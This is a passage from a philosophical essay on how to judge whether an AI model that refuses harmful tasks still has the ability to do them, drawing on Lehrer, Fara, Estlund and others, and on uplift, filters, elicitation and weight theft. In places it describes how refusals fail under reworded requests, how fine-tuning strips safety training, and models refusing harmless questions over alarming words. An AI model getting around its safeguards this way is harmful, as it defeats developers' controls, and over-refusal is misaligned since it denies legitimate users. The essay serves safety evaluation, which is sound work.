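Jaster does not say what proportion of successes is high enough, because she thinks it varies with the context. An example from *Ability, control, and chance* suggests that the proportion can be very low. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he managed it only in very specific circumstances. One success is enough for a world record, but we would expect someone who said she could drive a bus to succeed much more often.

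Jaster also separates reliability from the quality of a performance. A pianist who plays a piece badly every time is perfectly reliable, and we may prefer one who often breaks off but sometimes plays it superbly. Jaster's rough model adds the two together,

success rate = (m × reliability) + (n × quality),

where m and n are weights that reflect what matters in the context. Quality, too, can be measured in several ways. Sometimes we care about the best performance, sometimes about the average, and with an emergency doctor perhaps about the worst.

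For many harmful tasks, a model's best performance deserves a lot of weight. A correct set of instructions can be saved, copied and reused, so a model that produces it once in 50 attempts may do as much damage as one that produces it every time. Reliability matters more when failed attempts have consequences. An agent that fails to break into a network may alert the network's defenders, and it might not get another 49 attempts.

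The other difficulty is knowing which of the 50 answers is correct. There is a 92% chance that at least one of them would work if the user followed it, but if he can't tell them apart and follows one at random, his chance of picking a correct answer is 5%, the same as if he had asked once. Mandelkern discusses a case with the same structure. Jim has ten buttons in front of him, one of which turns on the autopilot, and he doesn't know which. In one sense he certainly can turn it on, because there is a button that would do it if he pressed it. In another sense the chance that he can is only 10%.

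Even an imperfect check makes the correct answers much easier to find. Suppose the user's check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. On average it will accept about seven of the 50, and about 32% of those will be correct. He could then try them one after another if each trial is quick and easy. This is often true of software, because he can test each proposed attack against a copy of the program on his own computer. With a dangerous chemical, a trial may take weeks of work and scarce materials, and a wrong answer could injure him. A trained chemist could reject many of the bad answers by reading them, but would also need the model's help less than a beginner.

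## What if the model cannot try?

Austin's missed putt counts against only one half of the conditional analysis. The other half is that anyone who would succeed at something if she tried is able to do it. This half matters more for a model that refuses, because it lets an evaluator credit the model with abilities it never uses. But people who can't try pose a problem for it.

### The red sweets

Keith Lehrer gave the best-known example in 1968. He imagines that someone offers him a bowl of sweets, including small red balls of sugar. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't choose to take one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, and if he had chosen to take a red sweet, he would have taken one. By the conditional analysis, he is therefore able to take one, but Lehrer thinks he plainly isn't.

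*Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) discusses this case together with one from Susan Wolf, in which an attacker surprises a woman on a dark street. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, but fear has paralysed her so completely that she can't even consider screaming. Both people have a volitional incapacity, meaning they are unable to will, choose or try to do something.

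The examples work because philosophers judge such conditionals by the most similar situation in which the "if" clause is true. For Lehrer, that is presumably a situation in which he doesn't have the phobia and takes the sweet easily, so the conditional is true only because it describes what he would do without the phobia. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) mentions a variant about Len, who is in a coma. If Len tried to take a walk, he would have to be conscious, so he would succeed, but nobody thinks he can take a walk now.

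A defender of the analysis could deny that the conditional is true. Perhaps someone with a severe phobia who tried to take the sweet would fail. Mandelkern and colleagues have some sympathy for this reply, though it is much less convincing in Len's case.

Roderick Chisholm made the underlying point in 1964. As Kearl and Wallace explain in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, he objected that the conditional analysis leaves open whether the agent is able to try. It may be true that she would have acted differently if she had tried, but if she couldn't have tried, it doesn't follow that she could have acted differently.

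The obvious remedy is to add that the agent must also be able to try. But under the conditional analysis, being able to try means that she would try if she tried to try, which starts a regress. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the problem is especially bad for versions of the analysis that use the word "try". On the usual view, trying to take a sweet is the same action as taking it, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate event that comes first. Asking whether someone can try therefore repeats the original question. A version that uses "choose" could treat choosing as a special kind of action with its own explanation, but it would then no longer be a fully general account of ability.

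### Safety training that never fails

Harding and Sharadin raise this problem against their own account of what models can do. They imagine safety training that works perfectly, so that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin.

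Their five-step evaluation cannot help here, because it would discard every output, leaving nothing to assess. The evaluator has to rely on what would happen if the model did attempt the task, and it is hard to say what that situation would be. The weights and the input together determine how likely each output is. If no input leads to an attempt, the nearest situation in which an attempt occurs involves different weights and so, by their definition, a different model. The conditional would then be about a model similar to the perfect refuser, much as Lehrer's conditional is about a version of himself without the phobia.

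The perfect refuser may still have the competence. Suppose that two models both refuse every question about nerve agents, however it is worded. One learned a great deal of relevant chemistry in pretraining, while the other's developer removed all documents about that chemistry from its data. If perfect training removes the ability, the two models are equally unable to answer. But the first still has the chemistry in its weights, and the word "competence" is meant to mark this difference. Lehrer's verdict is more convincing about what he can do with the bowl in front of him than about whether he knows how to pick up a sweet.

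Perfect refusal is also hard to achieve. A language model assigns a score to each possible next token (a fragment of text), and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, so training alone can only make an attempt extremely improbable. Some procedures for choosing the next token cut off the least likely candidates or always take the most likely one, and under those settings a particular output may be impossible.

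### An action within reach

Harding and Sharadin suggest that they could deal with the perfect refuser by borrowing a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, whose "act conditional analysis" adds a set of available actions:

S can do X if and only if there is some action A, available to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A.

The action a person tries to do, A, can be the same as the action they are able to do, X, or different from it. This helps account for things that people can do only when they aren't trying to. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but not by trying to, because concentrating on his breathing would disturb it. If he works on a paper instead, he will breathe normally.

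The analysis handles the red sweets by counting only actions that are available to the agent. If Lehrer's phobia is so strong that trying to take one isn't available to him, and nothing else he could try would lead to his taking one, the analysis correctly implies that he can't. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an action is typically available if the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of it, given the goal in question. They accept that this varies with context. Someone who turns down a dinner invitation by saying he isn't able to come because he is going to a film may be speaking truly, since he has already ruled the dinner out. If his friend replies that he is able to come and should skip the film, she seems to be right too, because she has put the dinner back among his options.

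This definition has trouble with people who misjudge themselves. Kittle points out that someone can have a phobia without knowing it. Such a person might deliberate sensibly, decide to take a red sweet and then find that he can't try. Kearl and Wallace describe a woman whose therapist has misled her about her phobia, so she has every reason to think she can take the sweet. In both cases the action passes the test of reasonableness, but the person can't do it. Kearl and Wallace think that Mandelkern and colleagues can avoid this by making what is available depend on all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know.

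For language models, Harding and Sharadin propose something simpler. They measure how available an action is by the probability that the model performs it, which is the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. In symbols,

availability of A = Σ P(y | x, B),

where the sum runs over every output y that would count as doing A, x is the input and B stands for the background conditions. If no text could count as doing A, its availability is zero. What the model could reasonably conclude, or believes about itself, plays no part.

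Availability has to come in degrees for this to work. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random. By luck, it could produce any text, including a flawless answer to a chemistry question. If any probability above zero made an action available, "output this exact text" would be an available action that leads to success, and UNIFORM would be able to do everything. But if it picks from 100,000 tokens and the answer is 100 tokens long, the probability of that exact text is one in 10^500, which is so low that no realistic amount of use would make it likely to appear.

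### One attempt in a million

A refusing model's attempts may be rare but still far more common than that. Suppose a model attempts one in a million harmful requests of a certain kind and refuses the rest. An attempt in a single conversation is so unlikely that we would naturally say it isn't available. But by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one attempt in a million independent requests is 1 − 0.999999^1000000, or about 63%.

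| Harmful requests | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If 80% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one successful answer in a million requests is about 55%.

The rows have the same weights and differ only in how often people ask, so a developer could make the action more available just by gaining customers. This is reasonable if we want to know whether something will happen while the product is in use, but strange for an account of what the model itself can do. If ability required a high enough probability of trying, two models with the same knowledge could differ in ability just because one refused more often.

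An evaluator also has to decide how improbable an attempt must be before it counts as unavailable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for success on reasoning problems. A correct answer counts as statistically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and the model can solve the problem reliably above the higher one. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. An evaluator could set two similar thresholds for attempts, but a lower threshold that is safe for a research prototype with a hundred users might be far too high for a product with a hundred million.

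Few tests are large enough to find attempts this rare. By the method used earlier for failures, an evaluator needs about three million refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the attempt rate is below one in a million. Ten thousand in a row show only that it is below about 300 in a million, or 0.03%. "It never tried in our tests" is therefore a much weaker claim than the "never" in Harding and Sharadin's example.

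The figure of 63% also depends on every request being equally likely to lead to an attempt. If the model attempted the task only under one unusual wording, the first user to find that wording could share it, and the average would soon be out of date.

### Does the repair assume what it should explain?

Kearl and Wallace think that accounts built on available actions take too much for granted. According to the act conditional analysis, a golfer can make a shot because aiming to the right of a certain tree is available to him and would get the ball onto the green. But calling this action available already means that he is able to try it. The analysis explains more complicated abilities through basic ones, such as the ability to aim or decide, but leaves the basic ones unexplained.

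They object only to using the analysis to explain what abilities are in terms of something else. They accept starting from unexplained abilities if the aim is to work out when sentences containing "can" are true, which is mainly what Mandelkern and colleagues were doing.

Kittle raises a related objection, a dilemma about any condition we add to rule out the red sweets counterexample. If the condition is not an adequate account of being able to try, new versions of the counterexample will satisfy it. If it is adequate, then it is already an account of being able to act, because trying is just acting, and the conditional is unnecessary.

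The probability version has a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a programmer can in principle calculate the probability of an output from the weights, the input and the sampling procedure without knowing anything about abilities. But the other half of Kittle's dilemma still applies, because a chance of trying may not amount to being able to try. In one of his examples, Kasumi is deciding at one o'clock whether to go cycling or read a novel. Unknown to her, there is a 0.01% chance that someone will ring at 1:05 to say that she has won a car, which she could then claim just by confirming her details. Nobody rings. It was possible that she would accept the prize at 1:06, but Kittle denies that it was in her power, even though her chance of trying was a hundred times that of the model that attempts one request in a million.

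The cases differ because Kasumi needed a phone call from someone else, while the model needs only an unlikely draw from its own probabilities. But a lucky draw does not look much like control. The probability reading seems more useful for predicting harmful outputs than for explaining ability.

David Lewis, in notes published after his death, tried to do without chances of this kind. As Kearl and Wallace present his account, someone is able to do a thing if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were slightly different. On this account, a refusal that disappears when the user changes a few words is hardly an obstacle, while the perfect refuser's training clearly is. This fits how testers think about safeguards, since they care more about how much they had to change before a model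 complied than about whether it refused once. Kearl and Wallace object that Lewis, too, takes basic actions for granted.

### People who can't bring themselves to act

Political philosophers have debated much the same question. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) asks whether a theory of justice is false if people are too selfish to live up to it. He grants that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. If being unable to bring yourself to do something made you unable to do it, selfish people would have fewer duties. He therefore distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring yourself to do it, and proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up.

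Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he can't bring himself to make the effort. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty. He leaves open whether phobias, addictions and compulsions are different, so his view doesn't conflict with Lehrer's. He also distinguishes having a duty from being to blame for failing in it. Someone whose fear of heights keeps her from crossing a glass bridge to save lives may have a good excuse, even though she ought to have crossed.

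Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that "try and not give up" is ambiguous. He compares two people who want to write a book. Danny stops after a week because he can't be bothered, which doesn't show that he is unable to write one. Claudia writes well and works hard for a year, until despair and lack of confidence defeat her. She starts again several times with new ideas, and the same thing happens each time. Wiens concludes that Claudia can't write a book. On his version, a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed given repeated attempts in good faith. A lack of motivation can then take away an ability, provided the person has sincerely tried to overcome it.

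*Reply to Wiens* (Estlund, 2015) gives counterexamples in which people give up for ordinary reasons after a serious effort. Tal leaves his law practice to write a book, works at it for months and then reluctantly decides he would rather be a lawyer. Even if he did this several times, it would be odd to say he was unable to write the book. Janna keeps her money out of apartheid South Africa for years at great cost, and finally gives in. If that made her unable to keep it out, she would have had no duty to do so.

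Estlund accepts that fear can destroy an ability. On a very high ladder, most people reach rungs they don't want to climb and won't. Much higher up, they may be so frightened that they can no longer think straight or control their muscles. He says reluctance becomes inability only at that point. The examples of Tal and Janna seriously weaken Wiens's definition as he words it, but they don't settle what to say about Claudia, who didn't simply change her mind.

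Much of the case for separating "can't do it" from "can't bring herself to do it" comes from the wish to keep people responsible. That reason does not apply easily to an AI model, because an evaluator who asks what a model can do is not usually trying to decide what it owes anyone. Estlund's and Wiens's definitions still give different results for agents that stop partway. Suppose a model always completes 30 steps of a 40-step attack on a test network and then declines to continue. Under Estlund's definition, it is able to carry out the attack if it would tend to succeed by continuing, but under Wiens's it may be unable to if we are prepared to call its attempts sincere. Estlund's definition is more useful for measuring competence, but the evaluator still has no evidence about the last ten steps.

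### Is there another route to the action?

Kadri Vihvelin applies a similar distinction to the clinical cases. She says that Wolf's victim is able to scream, since she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis, but can't bring herself to scream. Vihvelin thinks we go wrong because we confuse this with being unable to scream. Southwood and Gilabert argue that her reply fails whichever way we understand "bringing oneself" to do something.

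Suppose first that trying means acting on a choice reached by deliberating. Then Vihvelin is right that the victim may be able to scream even if she cannot bring herself to, since terror might stop her from deliberating but leave her free to scream on impulse. But the conditional analysis would then mean that a person can do something if and only if she would do it after deliberating, which is false. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through the door, you may be able to catch it even though you would miss it if you stopped to deliberate.

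If bringing oneself to act instead needs only the kind of choice that is part of every action, the cricket ball is no longer a problem. But someone who can't make even that choice has no way left to scream, and it is hard to see in what sense she is still able to. Vihvelin could insist that we are confusing two claims here too, but we say that the victim can't bring herself to scream because she has no way left to do it, and that is just as good a reason for saying that she can't scream.

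Southwood and Gilabert aim this dilemma at Vihvelin, not at Estlund, who sets such cases aside. It is persuasive about what the victim can do at that moment, but weaker against the claim that she still has the general ability to scream, which nobody would doubt the next morning.

A model might refuse a task whenever someone asks for it outright, but do it as a small part of a larger job. Training would then have closed one route to the task and left another open, so the model would still be able to do the task, even by a strict standard. The perfect refuser is a model with every route closed, but testers can never check all of them.

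Southwood and Gilabert also suggest that being incapable of a choice might mean being robustly disposed not to make it. By that standard, a model that refuses under every wording is incapable of trying. But so is anyone whose unwillingness is firm enough, including people we would never think of as having an incapacity.

### When "I can't" expresses character

Bernard Williams wrote about such people in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). The pharmacist who would rather lose her licence than harm a customer might tell someone who asks for a lethal dose, "I can't do that." She has reached this conclusion by considering what the act would be, and she doesn't mean that she lacks the skill or that a phobia stops her. Williams thought that this kind of incapacity expresses a person's moral life, and that we usually mention it as praise. If she lost it, we would think her character had become worse, whereas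 we would congratulate Lehrer on losing his aversion.

The phobic and the pharmacist may refuse equally often, but different things would change their behaviour. The phobic reacts to the look of the sweet, so he would refuse a red one that could save his life but might happily eat one dyed green. What matters to the pharmacist is what the act would do. She would refuse a disguised request if she saw through it, but she might prepare the same drug for a vet who had to put down a horse.

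Some refusals by models resemble the phobic's in this respect, because they depend on appearances. The model turns down a harmless question that contains an alarming word and answers a dangerous one that doesn't. A refusal is more like the pharmacist's if the model still refuses when the request is reworded, but answers when the purpose is really harmless. An evaluator can test for this difference without deciding whether the model feels aversion or has principles.

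In other respects a refusing model is like neither of them. The phobic has a fear he may want to be rid of, and the pharmacist has values she would defend, but it is unclear whether a language model has anything like either. Its safety training may have produced something close to a judgment about harm, only a sensitivity to certain phrases, or a mixture that varies by subject.

The comparison does matter for risk, because what a model responds to affects how its refusals are likely to fail. A model that reacts to appearances can be misused by anyone who describes a harmful task in harmless words, and it will also turn away many legitimate users. A model that responds to the purpose of a request should be less prone to both failures, but a convincing lie about the purpose may still work, as a forged prescription might work on the pharmacist. Testers would therefore look for different weaknesses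 in each. Both models also have a weakness that the pharmacist lacks, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy it and try to train the copy to behave differently.

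## Which ability is meant, and does it belong to the model, the product or the user?

Two people can agree on every fact about a model that refuses harmful tasks and still disagree about whether it can write a computer virus. One may be thinking of what the model has learned, and the other of what the company's website will produce. They may also mean different kinds of ability, since "can" sometimes refers to a skill alone and sometimes to a skill and the chance to use it.

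### With and without a racquet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two tennis players to explain the distinction between general and specific ability, which it credits to Honoré and Mele. One is a trained player standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other has had the same training but is miles from a court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, because she learned how and has done it many times.

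Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, traces a similar idea to Austin, who noticed that "he can" may mean that someone has the ability, the opportunity, or both. A British citizen can apply for a passport even if he would fill in the form badly. Similarly, anyone with an account can use an AI model to write software, even if he knows nothing about programming.

A model's competence is a general ability, so the model keeps it even when nobody is running it, much as a tennis player keeps the ability to serve during a train journey. But evaluators only see the model perform in particular set-ups, so they have to infer the general ability from a range of specific abilities.

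Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities is useful for comparing products. A narrow ability depends only on what the agent is like inside, so exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and therefore the same narrow abilities, but Fable 5 runs behind filters that were lifted for Mythos 5, so their wide abilities differ. A person can lack a narrow ability but still have the general one. For example, a player with a sprained wrist may lack the narrow ability to serve this week but keep the general ability. A finished model's weights don't change between conversations, so for most purposes its narrow abilities are its general ones.

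General abilities also differ in the range of conditions they cover. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot, who can do it to any music. Both keep their abilities when the room is silent, but in the encyclopedia's terms Marvin's is much more "local" and Margot's more "global". Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) describes a sturdy brick with one weak spot. The brick isn't fragile, because it survives nearly every blow, but it shatters when hit there in the right way. A model that gives a harmful answer under one wording in ten thousand resembles this brick.

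### "Can" in view of what?

In a 1976 paper on time travel, David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, since he had the right kind of larynx and nervous system. But he also wrote that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he couldn't speak Finnish. Both statements are true, because the first is only about what his anatomy allows, while the second also depends on the fact that he never learned the language. The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in 1977 that "can" has one core meaning, which a phrase beginning "in view of" completes. Speakers usually leave the phrase out and rely on context to supply it.

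On this approach, if F is the set of facts that we hold fixed,

Given a set of facts F, S can do A if and only if there is a possible situation in which every fact in F holds and S does A.

Adding a fact to F can only rule situations out, so holding more facts fixed may change a "yes" to a "no" but never the reverse.

Success in one possible situation is too weak a requirement for saying that a language model has an ability, so Harding and Sharadin require reliable success. Under their requirement, holding an extra fact fixed can also count in a model's favour. For example, if we hold fixed that the model has a calculator, it will get a larger share of its sums right.

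When people say what a model can do, they may be holding fixed any of the following:

- the weights, including whatever safety training did to them;
- the instructions it runs under, which the company usually places before the user's first message;
- the tools it has, such as a program for running code;
- the filter around it;
- the people who may alter it, by rewriting the instructions, switching off the filter or retraining the weights.

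A person's abilities can depend on tools as much as a model's can. Kittle quotes a conversation in which a doctor is shocked to hear that a patient with crippled hands can write. The patient's husband explains that she uses a wand and a computer with a very sensitive keyboard. Her ability is stable and reliable, but describing it without mentioning the computer would be misleading.

Suppose a company's model knows a great deal about software flaws. It refuses when a member of the public asks for an exploit, but it attempts nearly every such request under the instructions the company wrote for a vetted security firm. It succeeds in 20% of its attempts without tools, and in 80% when it can run its code and correct the mistakes. The public version also has a filter that stops every exploit.

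| Facts held fixed | Can it produce a working exploit? |
|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, because it does so reliably under some instructions and with some tools |
| The weights and the public instructions | No, it refuses |
| The weights and the firm's instructions, without tools | Sometimes, in 20% of attempts |
| The weights, the firm's instructions and a tool for running code | Yes, in 80% of attempts |
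| The same, plus the public filter | No exploit reaches the user |
| Only that the company's engineers may change anything they like | Yes, and they could also teach it things it doesn't know now |

Under the conditional analysis, the refusal wouldn't count, so the answer in the second row would be different. The last row describes what the company could make from the model. That sets too low a bar for measuring competence, because engineers with enough time and data could teach the ignorant model to write exploits too.

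The right row depends on the evaluator's purpose. Harding and Sharadin point out that someone using a model through a website normally controls only the prompt, so an evaluator who wants to know what the model will do there should hold everything else fixed. In some customer service products, users can only choose prompts from a menu. A thief who steals the weights leaves the instructions and the filter behind, so an evaluator worried about theft should hold only the weights fixed. Once the evaluator has chosen a row, an experiment can show whether the answer is yes or no.

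### The perfect filter and the pile of uranium

Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that, unlike real ones, never fails to stop a model from producing a certain kind of harmful output. They conclude that the model and filter together lack the ability to produce such outputs. The model itself keeps its general ability to produce them and lacks only the ability to do so when deployed with that filter. The filter is what philosophers who study dispositions call a mask, something that stops an ability or disposition from showing without removing it. The standard example is packing material around a fragile glass, which keeps the glass from breaking when someone drops the box but doesn't make it any less fragile.

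Alexander Bird's example of a pile of uranium, which Whittle describes, is even closer to the filter. A fail-safe mechanism monitors the pile's radioactivity and, if it reaches a critical point, lowers boron rods that absorb the radiation. Bird says that the uranium is still disposed to undergo a chain reaction with the rods lowered, but the uranium-pile-with-boron-rods-lowered, considered as a single object, is not. Whittle borrows the hyphens to distinguish what belongs to the thing being described from what surrounds it. Similarly, "the model, with a filter" and "the model-with-a-filter" may differ in what they can do.

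The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. Developers test their models with and without filters, so by this rule the filter is part of the surroundings. Harding and Sharadin think it is better to treat several models connected in a complicated arrangement as a new model.

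The word "mask" describes some filters better than others. A filter that checks requests may stop the model from receiving the question, which leaves it like the player without a racquet. A filter that checks finished answers acts only after the model has used its ability to write the exploit, and it hides the result from the user. An evaluator with access to the blocked text could grade it like any other answer.

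### Can safety training be a mask?

Packing material, boron rods and content filters can all be removed without changing the thing they act on. But safety training alters the weights, which make the model what it is. If training can mask an ability, the mask is part of the model itself.

Michael Fara developed the best-known account of masked abilities. According to *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism* (Pruss, 2013), Fara holds that someone is able to do B in circumstances C if and only if she has a disposition to do B when trying to do B in C. This resembles the conditional analysis, but something can have a disposition even when the matching conditional is false. Fara's example is a piece of wood, which is disposed to burn when heated but won't burn if heated in a vacuum chamber. On his account, Austin's golfer could also keep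 his ability after missing the putt.

Fara wanted to answer an example by Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones is thinking about killing Smith. Without Jones's knowledge, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him kill Smith if he shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones kills Smith on his own, so the device never acts. It looks as if Jones could not have done otherwise, but Fara can reply that he could have, because the device would only have masked his ability not to kill Smith.

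A mask can be inside someone's head, as Black's device is, but the device is still a separate object that a surgeon could remove, leaving Jones as he was. Refusal training adjusts the same weights that store the model's knowledge of chemistry, so on some accounts of dispositions it can't count as a mask. As Whittle explains, Sungho Choi says that an object has a disposition if it would react in the typical way under ordinary conditions, and he counts only conditions outside the object. A packed glass can still count as fragile because packing is an unusual thing to find around a glass. That reasoning wouldn't apply if something about the glass itself kept it from breaking.

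But Choi's rule seems too strict for people. Whittle mentions Sally, who is able to sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. The aunt triggers the freezing, but it happens in Sally, and nobody would say that she loses the ability to sing when her aunt walks in and regains it when her aunt leaves. Sally is much like a model that explains a piece of chemistry to a student but refuses when the same chemistry appears in a request about poisoning someone. The model's success with the student is evidence that it still has the knowledge when it refuses.

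The comparison is weaker for a model that refuses everything on a subject, since there may be no user it would still answer. Safety training might have left the model's knowledge in place and added a tendency to refuse, or it might have overwritten the knowledge. The first would be like packing a glass to protect it, which masks its fragility. The second would be like tempering the glass, a heat treatment that reduces its fragility by changing the stresses inside it. A model trained in the first way still has the ability, even though what masks it is inside the model, whereas a model trained in the second way has lost it.

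On Fara's account, a mask interferes after the agent has started trying, as the vacuum interferes after someone has heated the wood. A refusing model doesn't try, so strictly speaking its refusal isn't a case of masking, just as a glass's fragility isn't masked when nobody has struck it. The model may well have the ability by Fara's definition, but that depends on whether it is disposed to succeed when it tries, not on whether anything is masked. We can still call safety training a mask in a looser sense, since the competence survives and the training masks the model's tendency to produce the answer on request.

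### The locked office

Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* begins with the ordinary thought that we often have abilities we don't exercise. But Clarke has argued, against accounts like Fara's, that an agent whose ability is blocked may be unable to act in an ordinary sense of the word. For example, someone tied to a chair is in this sense unable to walk, even if the ropes only mask her ability.

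*Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (Kittle, 2015) gives the example of Olivia, who is sitting in her office when someone sneaks up and locks the door from the outside. She is awake, she can walk and turn door handles, and she could decide to leave, so she is able to leave in a sense that a person with severe paralysis would not be. In another sense she is unable to leave, because the door is locked.

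Whittle, who independently reached many of the same conclusions as Clarke, offers a way to reconcile the two claims. An ability that covers a wide range of situations can be masked in one of them without being lost. But if we write every relevant circumstance into the description of the ability, nothing is left that could mask it. Sally has the ability to sing, which her aunt's presence masks, but she lacks the ability-to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present. Likewise, a model may have the ability to write exploits but lack the ability-to-write-exploits-behind-this-filter.

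This seems right, and it means that Fara and Clarke needn't disagree about Olivia's office. They disagree about which ability matters for free will, and there Clarke's side has a strong case, since what Olivia does next is not up to her. For AI models, which ability matters depends on the risk. A regulator who wants to know whether a product will give its customers exploits tomorrow should look at its refusals, which are like Olivia's locked door. A regulator who is worried about theft of the weights should assume that the thief can get past those refusals. The product's refusals therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about theft, and what the weights contain isn't enough to make the product dangerous for its customers.

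### What a person can do with the model

Whittle and her friend Tom might be able to lift a piano together even if neither could do it alone. The ability then belongs to the pair. Many worries about AI are about what a person and a model can do together, which doesn't follow from what the model can do alone.

Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malicious software even though inexperienced programmers might be able to create it using the model. Suppose that the model never produces a complete working program but explains error messages clearly. Of the beginners who attempt the job, 5% finish it alone and 45% finish it with the model's help. A large share of beginners can then create the software with the model, although the model can't create it itself.

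The reverse is just as possible. A model might write faultless instructions for a delicate laboratory procedure that takes years of practice to carry out. A beginner who followed them would spoil the samples every time, so the beginner couldn't do the procedure even with the model's help. If the product had a filter that always blocked such instructions, even an expert couldn't get them.

Evaluators who care about misuse therefore often measure how much difference the model makes, which they call uplift:

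uplift = P(user succeeds with the model) − P(user succeeds without it).

For the beginners, the uplift is 45% − 5%, or 40 percentage points. An experienced programmer who would finish the job 95% of the time without the model can gain at most five points, however competent the model is. Uplift therefore depends on both the model and its users, and a model that makes almost no difference to one group may be dangerous in the hands of another.

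In its recent releases, Anthropic acted on the difference between the model and the product. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities to be safe for general release. Two months later, it described Fable 5 as having similar capabilities but released it to the public with filters.

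By November Anthropic no longer thought its misuse classifiers were good enough for its next models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Better classifiers will change what members of the public can do with these models without changing the models' weights.

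In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is reasonable for a finished product built on a very capable model, but it leaves out the model's own competence.

Anthropic also announced a measure to make it harder for people to get around the filters by accessing the weights directly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and is using the six weeks partly to set up computing systems that will better protect model weights from theft.

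## If a model succeeds only after its safety training is removed, could it do the task before?

In the invented test of four models, one model refused all 100 questions, but a copy retrained to remove its safety training got 80 right. This doesn't prove that the original could have got 80 right too, because the retraining may have taught the copy some of the answers.

Whether a model already had an ability matters for safety as well as for philosophy. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information. They also note that a model with the ability and one without it can look identical before training, and that both can score higher afterward, so a better score doesn't show which one an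 evaluator started with.

### Aristotle's grammarian

In *On the Soul*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes three ways a person can be a "knower" (the term used in the translation on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). Any human being is a knower because humans are a kind of creature that can have knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower even while thinking about something else. Someone using that knowledge, for instance to recognise a particular letter A, is a knower in the fullest sense.

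The untaught person and the idle grammarian are both only potential knowers, but they become actual knowers in different ways. The untaught person needs instruction, which changes him, while the grammarian can use his knowledge whenever he likes, as long as nothing external stops him. Aristotle writes that what brings the grammarian to use it "ought not to be called teaching but something else", and that it would be absurd to say that building a house alters a builder. He compares the two kinds of potential to the different senses in which a boy and a grown man could be a general.

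A model that doesn't know the chemistry resembles Aristotle's untaught person, and a model that knows it but refuses to discuss it resembles his grammarian. What Aristotle calls "something else" in the grammarian's case, evaluators would call elicitation. The comparison is imperfect because the obstacle for the refusing model is in its own weights rather than outside it. Aristotle could also distinguish his two cases by asking whether the person had changed, but retraining changes a model's weights whether or not it teaches the model anything.

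People can also fall between Aristotle's two cases. A woman who spoke Portuguese as a child but hasn't used it for 30 years might be unable to order a meal on her first day in Lisbon, yet be chatting with the neighbours a week later. We would conclude that she had kept most of her Portuguese, because nobody learns a language from nothing in a week.

### The cost test

Harding and Sharadin apply similar reasoning to models. They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They therefore don't count the fine-tuned model's success as the original's. But if the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training, they take the success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They add that the amount of computing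 needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

The argument relies on broad skills requiring a lot of training. If a model solves a wide range of new problems after seeing three examples, those examples can't have contained everything it needed, so the rest must have come from its earlier training.

OpenAI used a version of this test in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an early model for writing software. An appendix gives two conditions, either of which is enough to count a model as capable of a task, even if the ability is latent:

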